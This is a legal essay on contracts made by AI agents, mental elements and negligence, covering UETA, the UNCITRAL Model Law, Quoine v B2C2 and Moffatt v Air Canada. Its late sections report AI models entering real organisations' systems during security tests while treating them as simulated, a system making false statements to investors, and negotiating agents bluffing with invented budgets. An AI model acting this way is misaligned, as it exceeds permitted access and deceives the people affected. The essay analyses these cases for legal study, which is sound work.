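Protection against pressure is the hardest purpose to settle, because neither side has good evidence. Human witnesses probably miss much of the pressure. The government's guidance recommended recording video-witnessed wills partly so that a court could later look for signs of undue influence, and software might one day find those signs more reliably than a neighbour acting as a witness. That would be a reason to use software alongside human witnesses before replacing them with it, since a witness who ignores obvious pressure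 can at least be called to explain why.

Letting a person take part remotely also makes it easier to reduce what that person does. A witness in the room has little else to attend to, while a person on a screen could approve one signing after another, with an AI agent preparing each. In pharmacies, the two-hour limit on absence guards against this by keeping the responsible pharmacist in the shop for most of the day, even when the remote connection is good.

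## Contracts made by software, and who is bound by them

Most everyday contracts require two parties to agree, but they don't require a signature or witness. The need for agreement seems to assume a human actor, since a program cannot agree to anything. Lawmakers noticed this early because, by the 1990s, companies' computers were already ordering parts from one another through standard messages known as electronic data interchange. The rules they wrote for those orders now also apply to AI agents. Under these rules, it is fairly clear whether a contract exists and who must perform it, but much less clear what happens when the software orders the wrong thing.

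### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer.

Under section 2(6), an electronic agent acts without review by an individual, and the official comment treats such a program as its user's tool. But the drafters wrote in 1999 that artificial intelligence could produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They added that courts might then interpret the definition accordingly, but did not say what a court should change.

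Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which the other side can prove in any manner, for instance by showing how reliable a password check is. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer programmed to issue a purchase order when stock falls within set limits. The drafters wanted to prevent records from being attributed to the machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". A commercial AI agent is usually programmed by one party and used by another, and the comparison with a tool suggests that its records are attributable to the user.

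Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the rule in nearly the same words.

A contract that nobody has read can still be binding, because contract law has always looked mainly at outward conduct. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US case law on which the drafters relied, defines an agreement as "a manifestation of mutual assent". A tenant who signs a lease without reading it has shown assent, whatever the tenant was thinking. A car park owner who installs a ticket machine has shown a willingness to contract with any driver who pays, even though the owner never learns of most of them. Under UETA, setting up an ordering program likewise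 supplies the intention needed to form a contract, as well as the intention needed for a signature.

This reasoning suits the stock computer, whose owner could have listed in advance every order it might place. It fits less well for an AI agent that negotiates discounts and penalty clauses in wording no person chose. But a business that sends an employee to negotiate doesn't know the final terms in advance either, so not knowing them can't be the whole objection.

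Section 10 deals with errors in records that pass between the parties. It has three rules:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the faulty record (cancel its effect), provided the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the record if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly notify the other party, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and have had no benefit from it.
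- In all other cases, the parties' contract and the general law apply, including the law of mistake.

The parties can't contract out of the individual's right or the law of mistake.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is much less detailed. In the U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* provides at 15 USC 7001(h) that nobody may deny a contract effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The subsection doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so other law, usually state law, has to settle that. The Act's definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, is slightly more precise than UETA's. It depends on whether an individual reviewed the action "at the time", so a manager who checks the orders the next morning does not take the program outside the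 definition.

Some websites cite this rule incorrectly. *Validity and Consumer Consent*, a page of compliance guidance, lists it as 7001(e), but subsection (e) covers whether the parties can keep and reproduce an electronic record. An auditor compiling a list of provisions should take the numbers from the official code.

### The UN convention, the model law and the European drafts

The 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts covers business contracts between parties in different countries. Article 12 protects contracts made by automated systems in much the same way as section 14 of UETA. Under Article 14, a natural person who makes an input error when dealing with another party's automated system, and gets no chance to correct it, can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. The article expressly gives the same right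 to the party that person was acting for, so a company can use it when a clerk makes the error.

UNCITRAL (2024) returned to the subject in July 2024, when it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the word "necessary" is there so that human oversight alone does not exclude a system from the definition. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous", which might suggest that a system has a will of its own.

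Article 7 sets out to whom a system's actions are attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, in a framework contract or by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. The user need not have known about the particular action, and an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to defeat attribution. Article 7 leaves liability to other law.

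Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is in square brackets because it is optional. Some who worked on the text thought the existing law of mistake was enough and worried that a special rule would interfere with it, while others thought the article could help countries whose law had gaps.

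A model law has no force until a parliament enacts it. By 2024, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and the 2005 convention was in force in 18. States may be slow to enact the new model law. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expected legislatures to need time and to put other matters first, so they drafted clauses that businesses can put into their contracts in the meantime.

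Those clauses are a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), a body that drafts model rules. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" and four ways of dealing with one. In 2025, ELI adopted principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumers. Unlike the UNCITRAL text, these also cover the contract under which the consumer gets the assistant.

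### An order for 10,000 tiles

Suppose the owner of a small building-supplies shop tells an AI agent to buy 100 bathroom tiles. The supplier packs tiles in boxes of 100, and the agent takes the instruction to mean 100 boxes. It orders 10,000 tiles at $3 each, for $30,000 instead of $300. The supplier's agent accepts within a second and books a lorry. None of the shop's 24 previous orders was for more than 150 tiles, but no human on either side looks at this order until the lorry arrives.

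Under UETA there is a contract, and the order is the shop's. Section 10 determines whether the shop can avoid it. The comment to that section treats a similar mistake, a buyer typing 1,000 instead of 100, as an error the section covers. If the shop and the supplier had agreed that each order would state the usual quantity and that the supplier would query anything ten times larger, the shop could avoid the order, provided its agent stated the usual quantity and the supplier's agent failed to ask. Without such an agreement, the section's first rule doesn't help the shop. Its second rule doesn't either, because no individual made the error.

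The remaining doctrine is mistake. Under the *Restatement*, a party who alone was mistaken can often escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party bears the risk. Twenty-four small orders are a good reason to suspect a mistake. But the *Restatement* defines a mistake as a belief that does not match the facts, and here the only possible belief is the owner's, that the agent was ordering 100 tiles. If the agent had been restocking under a standing instruction, the owner might have had no belief about the order at all. The supplier's knowledge is also hard to establish, because its agent had the order history but no person looked at it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, judges in Singapore had to decide whose knowledge counts when two trading programs make a contract.

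E-SIGN prevents the shop from arguing that the contract fails merely because software made it, and leaves the rest to state law.

If the supplier were abroad and the UN convention applied, the contract would again stand. Article 14 would have let the shop withdraw the figure if the owner had typed 10,000 into the supplier's website and found no way to correct it, but it does not protect the shop here because an AI agent produced the figure.

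The Model Law attributes the order to the shop under article 7, however surprising it was. In a country that has also enacted article 8, the shop has a good case that the supplier cannot rely on the order. The shop probably could not have expected the agent to confuse tiles with boxes, and the supplier should have seen that the order was out of line with the previous 24. The answer might be different if the agent's developer had published a warning about confusing units with packs, even if the shop had not read it, because the test is what the shop could reasonably have expected. If this had been the shop's first order, it might not have looked strange to the supplier, and the shop would probably owe the full $30,000. Even where article 8 applies, it does not change the order into one for 100 tiles.

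Under the ELI draft, the result depends on which options the parties chose. Under one definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside limits in the contract, so the shop would be helped only if the contract set a ceiling, such as 1,000 tiles. Another definition depends on what the parties could reasonably expect. The third compares the action with the settings the user gave the system, so the owner's instruction to buy 100 would probably be enough, even though the supplier could not see it.

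The choice of consequence matters as much. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer one clause that protects the shop more than article 8 does, because the shop isn't bound by an unexpected outcome even if the supplier had no reason to be suspicious. Under a second version, the order stands unless the shop promptly gives notice. A third lets the shop object and ask for a joint review, but if the supplier refuses to release the shop, the order presumably stands.

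The remaining clause lets the shop accept or refuse the order by giving prompt notice. If the price rose to $4 a tile before the shop had to decide, it could keep the delivery and be $10,000 ahead, and if the price fell, it could send everything back. The supplier would have little protection apart from the requirement that notice be prompt.

An older statute might unintentionally release the shop from its contract. Under Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), a party that deals with an electronic agent is not bound unless "a person representing that party" could have reviewed the terms before the contract was formed. If two agents finish in a second, no person has time to review the terms. The supplier could reply that review was possible because the owner could have set the agent to wait for approval. Either way, the clause assumes a human reviewer, which a reader could easily miss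 in a statute written to allow contracts by software.

### When the consumer has an agent too

Now suppose the buyer is a person renovating a bathroom who mistakenly enters a quantity of 10,000 at an online shop with no confirmation page. Section 10 of UETA allows the buyer to avoid the contract. This gives shops a reason to add a confirmation page, because the right no longer applies once a customer has had a chance to correct the order.

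The right to undo an error fits badly when the person's own AI agent does the shopping. It covers an error "made by the individual", and the official comment limits it to human error, classing an electronic agent's mistake as a "system error" and leaving it to the other rules. However, the comment on section 9 treats what an electronic agent does as its user's act, so a court might treat the agent's error as the user's too. The drafters were probably thinking of errors by the shop's machine, since ordinary shoppers had no agents in 1999. But a court that follows the comment on human error as written would have to reject the shopper's claim.

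The right may fail even when the human makes the mistake. Suppose a person mistypes an instruction and their agent orders 10,000 tiles, as instructed. The person has made an error, but in dealing with their own agent, not with "the electronic agent of another person". If the online shop supplied the agent, the right could apply again. The same typing error could therefore cost the person $30,000 or nothing, depending on whose agent they used.

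A confirmation page also protects consumers less when their agent reads it, because catching a mistake requires knowing what the buyer wanted. A shop that shows the page to the agent has arguably met the section's requirement to provide a chance to correct errors, but an agent that misunderstood the order will probably confirm it.

The law could require the agent to ask the buyer for confirmation. The European Commission proposed this on 11 November 2026 in its draft Digital Fairness Act (Legal 500, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Under article 26, a trader that offers consumers software able to make contracts would have to let each consumer choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a set price, for example) or none. With a limit of €500, the buyer would see the tile order before it went through. If the software's provider is paid for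 proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which would apply a year after it enters into force. Buyers would catch many wrong orders before they are placed, if they read what they confirm.

There is little sign of similar work on UETA. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted it, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), on subjects such as deed fraud, pets in divorce and whether shops must accept cash. None is about AI agents or electronic transactions. The Commission's wider list of *Study Committees* includes one on AI, but it covers use by state governments. The four acts the Commission approved in July cover trusts and estates, Indian child welfare, occupational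 licences for military families and transfers to minors, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

Delaware has a more radical plan. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a new type of company in which an AI agent could manage day-to-day affairs, under close supervision in a regulatory trial. A supplier could then sue the company for the price of the tiles, though payment would depend on what the company owned.

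### What the texts leave open

These texts link an agent's action to a person but mostly don't address authority. Suppose the shop's agent, told to buy tiles, also buys a $9,000 cement mixer. If a human employee had done this, a court would ask whether the shop had authorised the purchase or had led the seller to think so. Under article 7 of the Model Law, the question is instead who used the system "for that purpose". The shop used the system to buy things, but not to buy mixers. The guide leaves open how narrowly to read that purpose, adding only that article 7 is not meant to displace the law of agency.

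DeMott, in a 2026 article on AI agents and agency law, suggests borrowing the doctrine of apparent authority. The doctrine protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of what a principal has said or done, that an agent may act for the principal. The seller of the mixer can't see the agent's instructions, so the doctrine seems useful. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, doubts that it is needed, because the user of a tool is liable anyway. She also doubts that it fits, because it requires an outsider who perceives both a principal and an agent, and a customer dealing with a shopping bot may see only the company. When two AI agents deal with each other, there may be no human to perceive anything.

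Mik's first point is convincing for ordinary purchases, but treating the agent purely as a tool removes a limit on when the buyer is bound, as well as simplifying the analysis. A seller who relies on apparent authority must have reasonably believed that the purchase was permitted. If the agent is only a tool, the seller of the mixer can hold the shop to the contract even without that belief, unless the law of mistake or something like article 8 prevents this.

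Attribution is also harder when several people use one system. UNCITRAL drafted the Model Law with platforms in mind, where a third party runs software that both buyer and seller use. Suppose a marketplace's agent writes the order for 10,000 tiles and also accepts it. The ELI draft would attribute to each party the kinds of action that party would normally take, so the order would be the shop's and the acceptance the supplier's. Article 8 is harder to apply, because the same system had both the shop's instruction to buy 100 and the supplier's order history. If the system's information counts as the supplier's, the supplier should have known about the mistake, but if it also counts as the shop's, the shop can hardly call the order unexpected. Other law governs any claim by either of them against the marketplace for running a faulty agent.

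None of this helps people outside the contract. If the shop's agent sent so many requests while ordering that the supplier's website crashed, other customers might lose sales. Article 7 would not make the shop liable to them, because the Model Law applies only to forming and performing contracts. Courts must apply other law, and sometimes they reach a similar result. About three months before the Commission published its proposal, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the record before it, the court held that the person accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-misuse statute was the user who directed the agent. The decision interprets only that statute, and a negligence claim would raise different questions.

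Acts under public law are even further from what these rules cover. UETA applies to dealings with government as well as business, so an agent could send an electronic record to a public authority, but section 14 provides only for contracts. Tax assessments, building permits and refusals of benefits are not contracts, and many statutes require a named official to decide them. The Model Law offers little help here, because its drafters chose the word "action" over "decision" to avoid implying that an automated system has a will and can decide.

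## Intent and knowledge

Most serious crimes and some private claims have a mental element, so a court has to ask what the defendant intended, knew or foresaw, as well as what they did. An AI agent can do everything else such a rule describes while no person has the required state of mind. Contract law, by contrast, depends mainly on outward conduct, so it can bind a shop to an order that nobody read.

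### Four levels of fault

A person intends a result when they aim at it. Theft in English law requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, so someone who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake has not stolen it. Knowledge means awareness of a fact. Handling stolen goods is an offence only if the handler knows or believes the goods are stolen, so an innocent buyer of a stolen bicycle does not commit it.

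Recklessness usually means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. A person can commit criminal damage this way. In the leading English case, *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread to the building. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would have seen the risk, rather than whether the boys had.

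Under strict liability, the prosecution doesn't have to prove a mental element for some or all parts of the offence. A speeding driver is guilty even if the speedometer was wrong. AI agents raise few new problems here once the law has settled whose act it was. Offences that require intent, knowledge or recklessness are harder to apply to AI agents because they depend on what somebody was thinking.

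### How a company comes to know something

A company has no thoughts either, yet courts convict companies of crimes that require intent or knowledge. They do this by attributing a state of mind to the company, usually that of a human being. Under the traditional English rule, that person must be the company's "directing mind and will". In the leading case, from 1971, a supermarket chain avoided conviction over a misleading price because the branch manager at fault was too junior to count as the company.

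Parliament widened the rule in 2023, so a company can now be guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within his or her authority. A bill before Parliament in 2025 proposed extending this to all offences. A company can also be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or fraud by an employee or another person associated with it. American courts go further and sometimes add together what several employees knew, treating the company as knowing something that no single employee did (Gervais and Nay, *The Phantom Agent*, 2026).

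Each of these methods starts with something a human knew or intended, even if it is only a fragment. Shruti Rajagopalan writes, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. If an AI agent does a job from start to finish, there may be no officeholder's state of mind to attribute. The offence of failing to prevent fraud probably doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when an associated person commits the fraud, and an AI agent is not a person.

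### False statements that nobody checked

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) works through an example of this problem. The Commission published it to draw attention to legal difficulties with AI, and deliberately proposed no reforms. It attributes many of these difficulties to modern systems acting with little human control and learning behaviour that nobody taught them.

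These features affect causation as well as mental elements. The Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover, although it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Its makers might argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission doubts this argument would succeed, because the law can treat even a very unlikely harm as foreseeable. But makers who took every reasonable precaution might still not be liable.

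Supply chains make it harder to decide whom to sue. A hospital's diagnostic system may combine one company's model, another's data and a third's software, and it is unclear which of them owes the patient a duty of care. In public law, it is hard to tell what a system took into account. An official deciding on a spousal visa must consider the couple's relationship and ignore the applicant's hair colour. One can ask an official what they considered, but a model's answer to the same question may not be reliable. The paper ends by discussing legal personality for AI, without recommending it.

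Its example of a mental element comes from section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. Under that section, a person commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, if they intend it to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements or are reckless about whether it will. In the example, a company lets an AI system handle all its correspondence with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false statements about the company's products, and starts making them. No employee reads the messages before they go out, so none of them knows about the false statements.

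The system can't commit the offence, because it is not a legal person. The Law Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements and asks whether the company had the required mental element. Knowledge is difficult to prove, since nobody checked the statements. For recklessness, the prosecution must show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took it unreasonably. The company knew that the system was writing to investors but not what any particular message said. It may also have thought the risk remote, perhaps with good reason, given how the system had been developed and trained. If neither knowledge nor recklessness can be proved, nobody is criminally liable, even though investors signed because of false statements.

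The Commission leaves open whether the law should fill this gap. Plenty of harm done by humans isn't criminal either, and the Commission cites one academic who thinks criminal law can cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

The example is more convincing on knowledge than on recklessness. A person can be reckless about a kind of risk without knowing which message will be false, and the Commission says language models routinely produce false output and that this is well known. A sales director who lets a model write to investors unchecked could hardly claim that the risk never occurred to them. The prosecution may find it harder to show that someone senior enough to represent the company thought about it. The rule also gives companies a reason not to check their outgoing messages, because a company that reads them acquires knowledge that could convict it.

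### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

Judges in Singapore faced a civil version of the problem. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies using software designed by its co-founder, Max Boonen. On 19 April 2017, faults on an exchange run by Quoine left it with hardly any orders. The exchange's software then closed some customers' positions and bought the currency ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

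Quoine relied on the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A more flexible rule lets a court set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But when the programs made these trades, no human at B2C2 knew they were happening. Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange just before the trades.

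The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) called this "wholly artificial" and looked at the programmer instead. It reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer set it to do. To find out what B2C2 knew, the court therefore had to work back from the program's output to the programmer's state of mind. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract. Otherwise, someone could discover that the program was profiting from other people's mistakes, leave it running and still claim ignorance.

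The court asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the extreme price, and had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. It found that he had not. He chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, and partly so that the software would always have a price to work with. To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

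Besides its ruling on knowledge, the majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about a term of the contract, which was enough to defeat the stricter version of the defence. Lord Mance dissented. He reasoned that any human trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and that B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo trades that it could still easily reverse.

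### When nobody chose the behaviour

The majority's rule makes sense if a programmer decided what the program would do, but nobody decides in advance how a language model will respond to a particular order. Its developers choose the training data and methods, and its behaviour emerges from training. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, therefore questions whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for machine learning. It also quotes the UK Supreme Court's remark that judges, who are used to finding the governing mind of a corporation, "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots".

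*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* separates deterministic systems from those that can give different outputs for the same input. That distinction doesn't quite capture what matters, which is whether a person chose the output. Engineers can often make a language model repeat the same answer to the same question without anyone having chosen that answer.

The supplier's agent accepted the shop's mistaken order for 10,000 tiles. The people who shaped the agent's behaviour include the AI developer's staff, who have never heard of the shop, and a supplier employee who told the agent to sell as much as possible. If none of them considered that a buyer might confuse tiles with boxes, nobody had the knowledge that the *Quoine* test requires, and the shop is bound. The shop would be bound even if the agent had written in its log that the order was more than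 60 times larger than any before and was probably an error.

The part of the rule about later knowledge is easier to apply to an agent. If the supplier's manager read the log before the agent accepted the order and let the agent continue, a court could treat the supplier as knowing about the mistake. But this again gives the supplier a reason not to read the log.

### Looking to the person who deployed the agent

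One response is to judge the decision to use the agent, rather than what the agent did. On this view, criminal law blames people for their choices, and a program can't be blamed. But someone chose to put the agent to work, and that person could foresee a type of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. The decision was reckless if they were aware of a substantial risk and had no good justification for taking it.

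Gervais and Nay favour this approach for criminal law. They add the American doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it. Someone who refuses to test an opaque agent before using it in a high-risk setting might therefore be treated as aware of what the tests would have shown. They also suggest narrow endangerment offences, which would punish a dangerous deployment even if it caused no harm.

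The approach keeps the link between punishment and a real person's choice, but it covers only part of the gap. Being aware of a risk isn't enough for an offence that requires intent, and failing to ask isn't enough for wilful blindness. Awareness also has to mean more than knowing that AI agents sometimes misbehave, because everyone who uses them knows that, and every user would then meet part of the test for recklessness. A fair test has to depend on what the user knew about this agent doing this kind of work.

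### Inferring intent from the agent's conduct

Gervais and Nay also want courts to look at what the agent did. They argue that courts never observe intent directly, even in humans, and instead infer it from signs such as persistence and adapting to obstacles. They also argue that legal intent is a tool for deciding when a contract binds, who deserves blame and which risks need extra care. Companies can have intent for these purposes without having minds, so a mind can't be essential. If an agent's conduct shows the same signs, courts may treat it as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent. Gervais and Nay do not extend this argument to machine guilt in criminal law.

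They ran two experiments to see whether agents show these signs. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system in a test environment that created obstacles such as missing software, file permission errors and a corrupted configuration. Over 50 trials, with failures of varying order and severity, the agent never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all the obstacles were active than in the mildest trials, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start again with a different approach.

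In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in each of 100 sessions, without templates or a set strategy. One had to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, typically within half the permitted rounds. The agents proposed terms that weren't in their instructions, and they bluffed by inventing budget ceilings and costs.

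Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their experiments were controlled tests of a few behaviours, do not represent all AI systems, and prove nothing about consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, generated and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They present this as another example of autonomy, but it is also a reason for caution, because judging whether an agent has changed its goal or only its method takes some interpretation.

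The results support the claim that agents pursue goals persistently, but persistence falls well short of the mental element of most offences. When a jury infers intent from a burglar's persistence, it already knows that the burglar has a mind and is deciding what was in it. An agent's persistence may show only that its developer trained it to finish tasks. It is also weak evidence of whether the agent recognised a limit. In the first experiment, the file permission errors that the agent had to get past were simply faults, but in other circumstances the same error could mean that the owner had refused access.

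The negotiation result is more immediately useful as evidence of what people knew. A company that has read it can't easily claim it never imagined that its negotiating agent might invent a budget ceiling.

### Dropping the mental element

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the opposite premise, that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, anyone who hands a task to a program might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for making liability depend on a person's state of mind is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that others would find his words threatening, partly because people who fear prosecution may censor themselves.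 A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

They conclude that the law should use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or understood. It could presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule applies to a human only if they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use a program would instead have to act reasonably. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

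In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. This test makes no sense for a chatbot that invents a list of someone's crimes. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the designers took reasonable steps to prevent such output, as in a case about a badly designed product. They would also ask whether a user who published the output took reasonable care to check it.

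A 2023 US Senate bill would have done something similar for investors. It would have removed the mental element from securities violations involving AI and made the person responsible strictly liable unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. Under such a rule, the company in the Law Commission's example would no longer benefit from failing to check its messages, because it would have to explain why nobody did.

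The premise about liberty is the weak one, because liability can deter the people who would pay the damages or go to prison from lawful activity, even if it can't deter the program. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this by keeping the ordinary rules of defamation, with qualifications, for humans who publish what a program writes. Their argument is good for compensation and regulatory fines but weaker for imprisonment. The boys in *R v G* were cleared because they had not been aware of a risk that a reasonable person would have seen, and the same reasoning counts against imprisoning a user who failed to foresee what an agent would do.

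### Unauthorised access in a cybersecurity test

Computer-misuse offences are a hard test for all three approaches because they depend on both permission and a state of mind. The main US federal offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Even the federal offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional, unauthorised access. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires both an intention to secure access to a program or data and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

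*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) places the misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment.

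None of the people who ran the tests is an obvious offender. They intended a model to break into a practice machine that it was allowed to attack. According to Anthropic, nobody intended the models to enter outsiders' systems. The British offence requires knowledge that the access was unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough. Under the federal statute, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Amazon and Perplexity might mean that whoever directed the model counts as having accessed the systems, but the prosecution would still have to prove that person's intent.

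A developer may also learn of an incident late. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August. A duty to report what the developer knows would have had little effect before then. A developer that now repeated such a test without checking the network would be much easier to accuse of recklessness, though only where recklessness is enough for the offence.

Inferring intent from conduct gives a different answer for each model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It resembles a person who carelessly fails to check whether an entry is authorised, and so doesn't know that it isn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that the attack wasn't authorised, the model went ahead much less often.

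Claude Mythos 5 looks more like a case of wilful blindness. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran it with clearer evidence, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this behaviour "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. In law, recklessness is a person's conscious decision to take an unreasonable risk, so Anthropic's label does not decide whether a court would find recklessness.

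An unreleased research model investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. In most reruns from the same point, it continued the attack. Courts cannot rerun a human defendant's decision, so the law has never had to say what a defendant intended if they would stop in one run but continue in most others.

The models' written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what they believed. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about belief based on what the models had written. The persistence that Gervais and Nay measured doesn't resolve this uncertainty. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models never pursued anything except the exercise. That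 is good evidence of a goal, but the offence also depends on permission.

The objective approach of Ayres and Balkin is easier to apply because the affected organisations would not have to prove what any person or model was thinking. A court would ask whether Anthropic and its partner had taken reasonable care to isolate the test, tell the model which systems it could attack and monitor what it did. None of the instructions specified the permitted systems, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

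If that standard applied to everyone, it would criminalize people who open a file they mistakenly think is open to them. The knowledge requirement prevents this. Legislators could still protect these people by limiting the standard to those who develop or deploy AI agents and by using compensation and fines, while keeping prison for people who knew or consciously took the risk. The models' conduct would then be evidence of what a developer could have discovered beforehand. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted way to succeed, so a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have tested one.

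## The reasonable person

The reasonable person is an imaginary figure against whom courts measure real conduct. The careful driver, the careful surgeon and the careful developer are all versions of this figure. Courts use it most in negligence, the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. A claimant does not have to prove what the defendant was thinking, so it matters less that an AI agent has no mind. The difficulty is deciding how careful the agent, or the people behind it, should have been.

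### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The claimant also has to prove that the breach caused them harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

The Air Canada chatbot case applied these steps to a form of negligence that covers false statements. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care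 to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, would not otherwise have paid full fare for a last-minute flight, and lost $650.88.

The tribunal had very little evidence for its finding of breach. Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't know how the airline had built or tested it. The tribunal inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's weak excuses. That was fair to a defendant that offered no evidence, but it comes close to making the airline liable for the error itself, whether or not it had been careless.

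Courts apply the reasonable person standard at the second step, breach. The standard is objective, so doing one's best is no defence. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned a neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent man.

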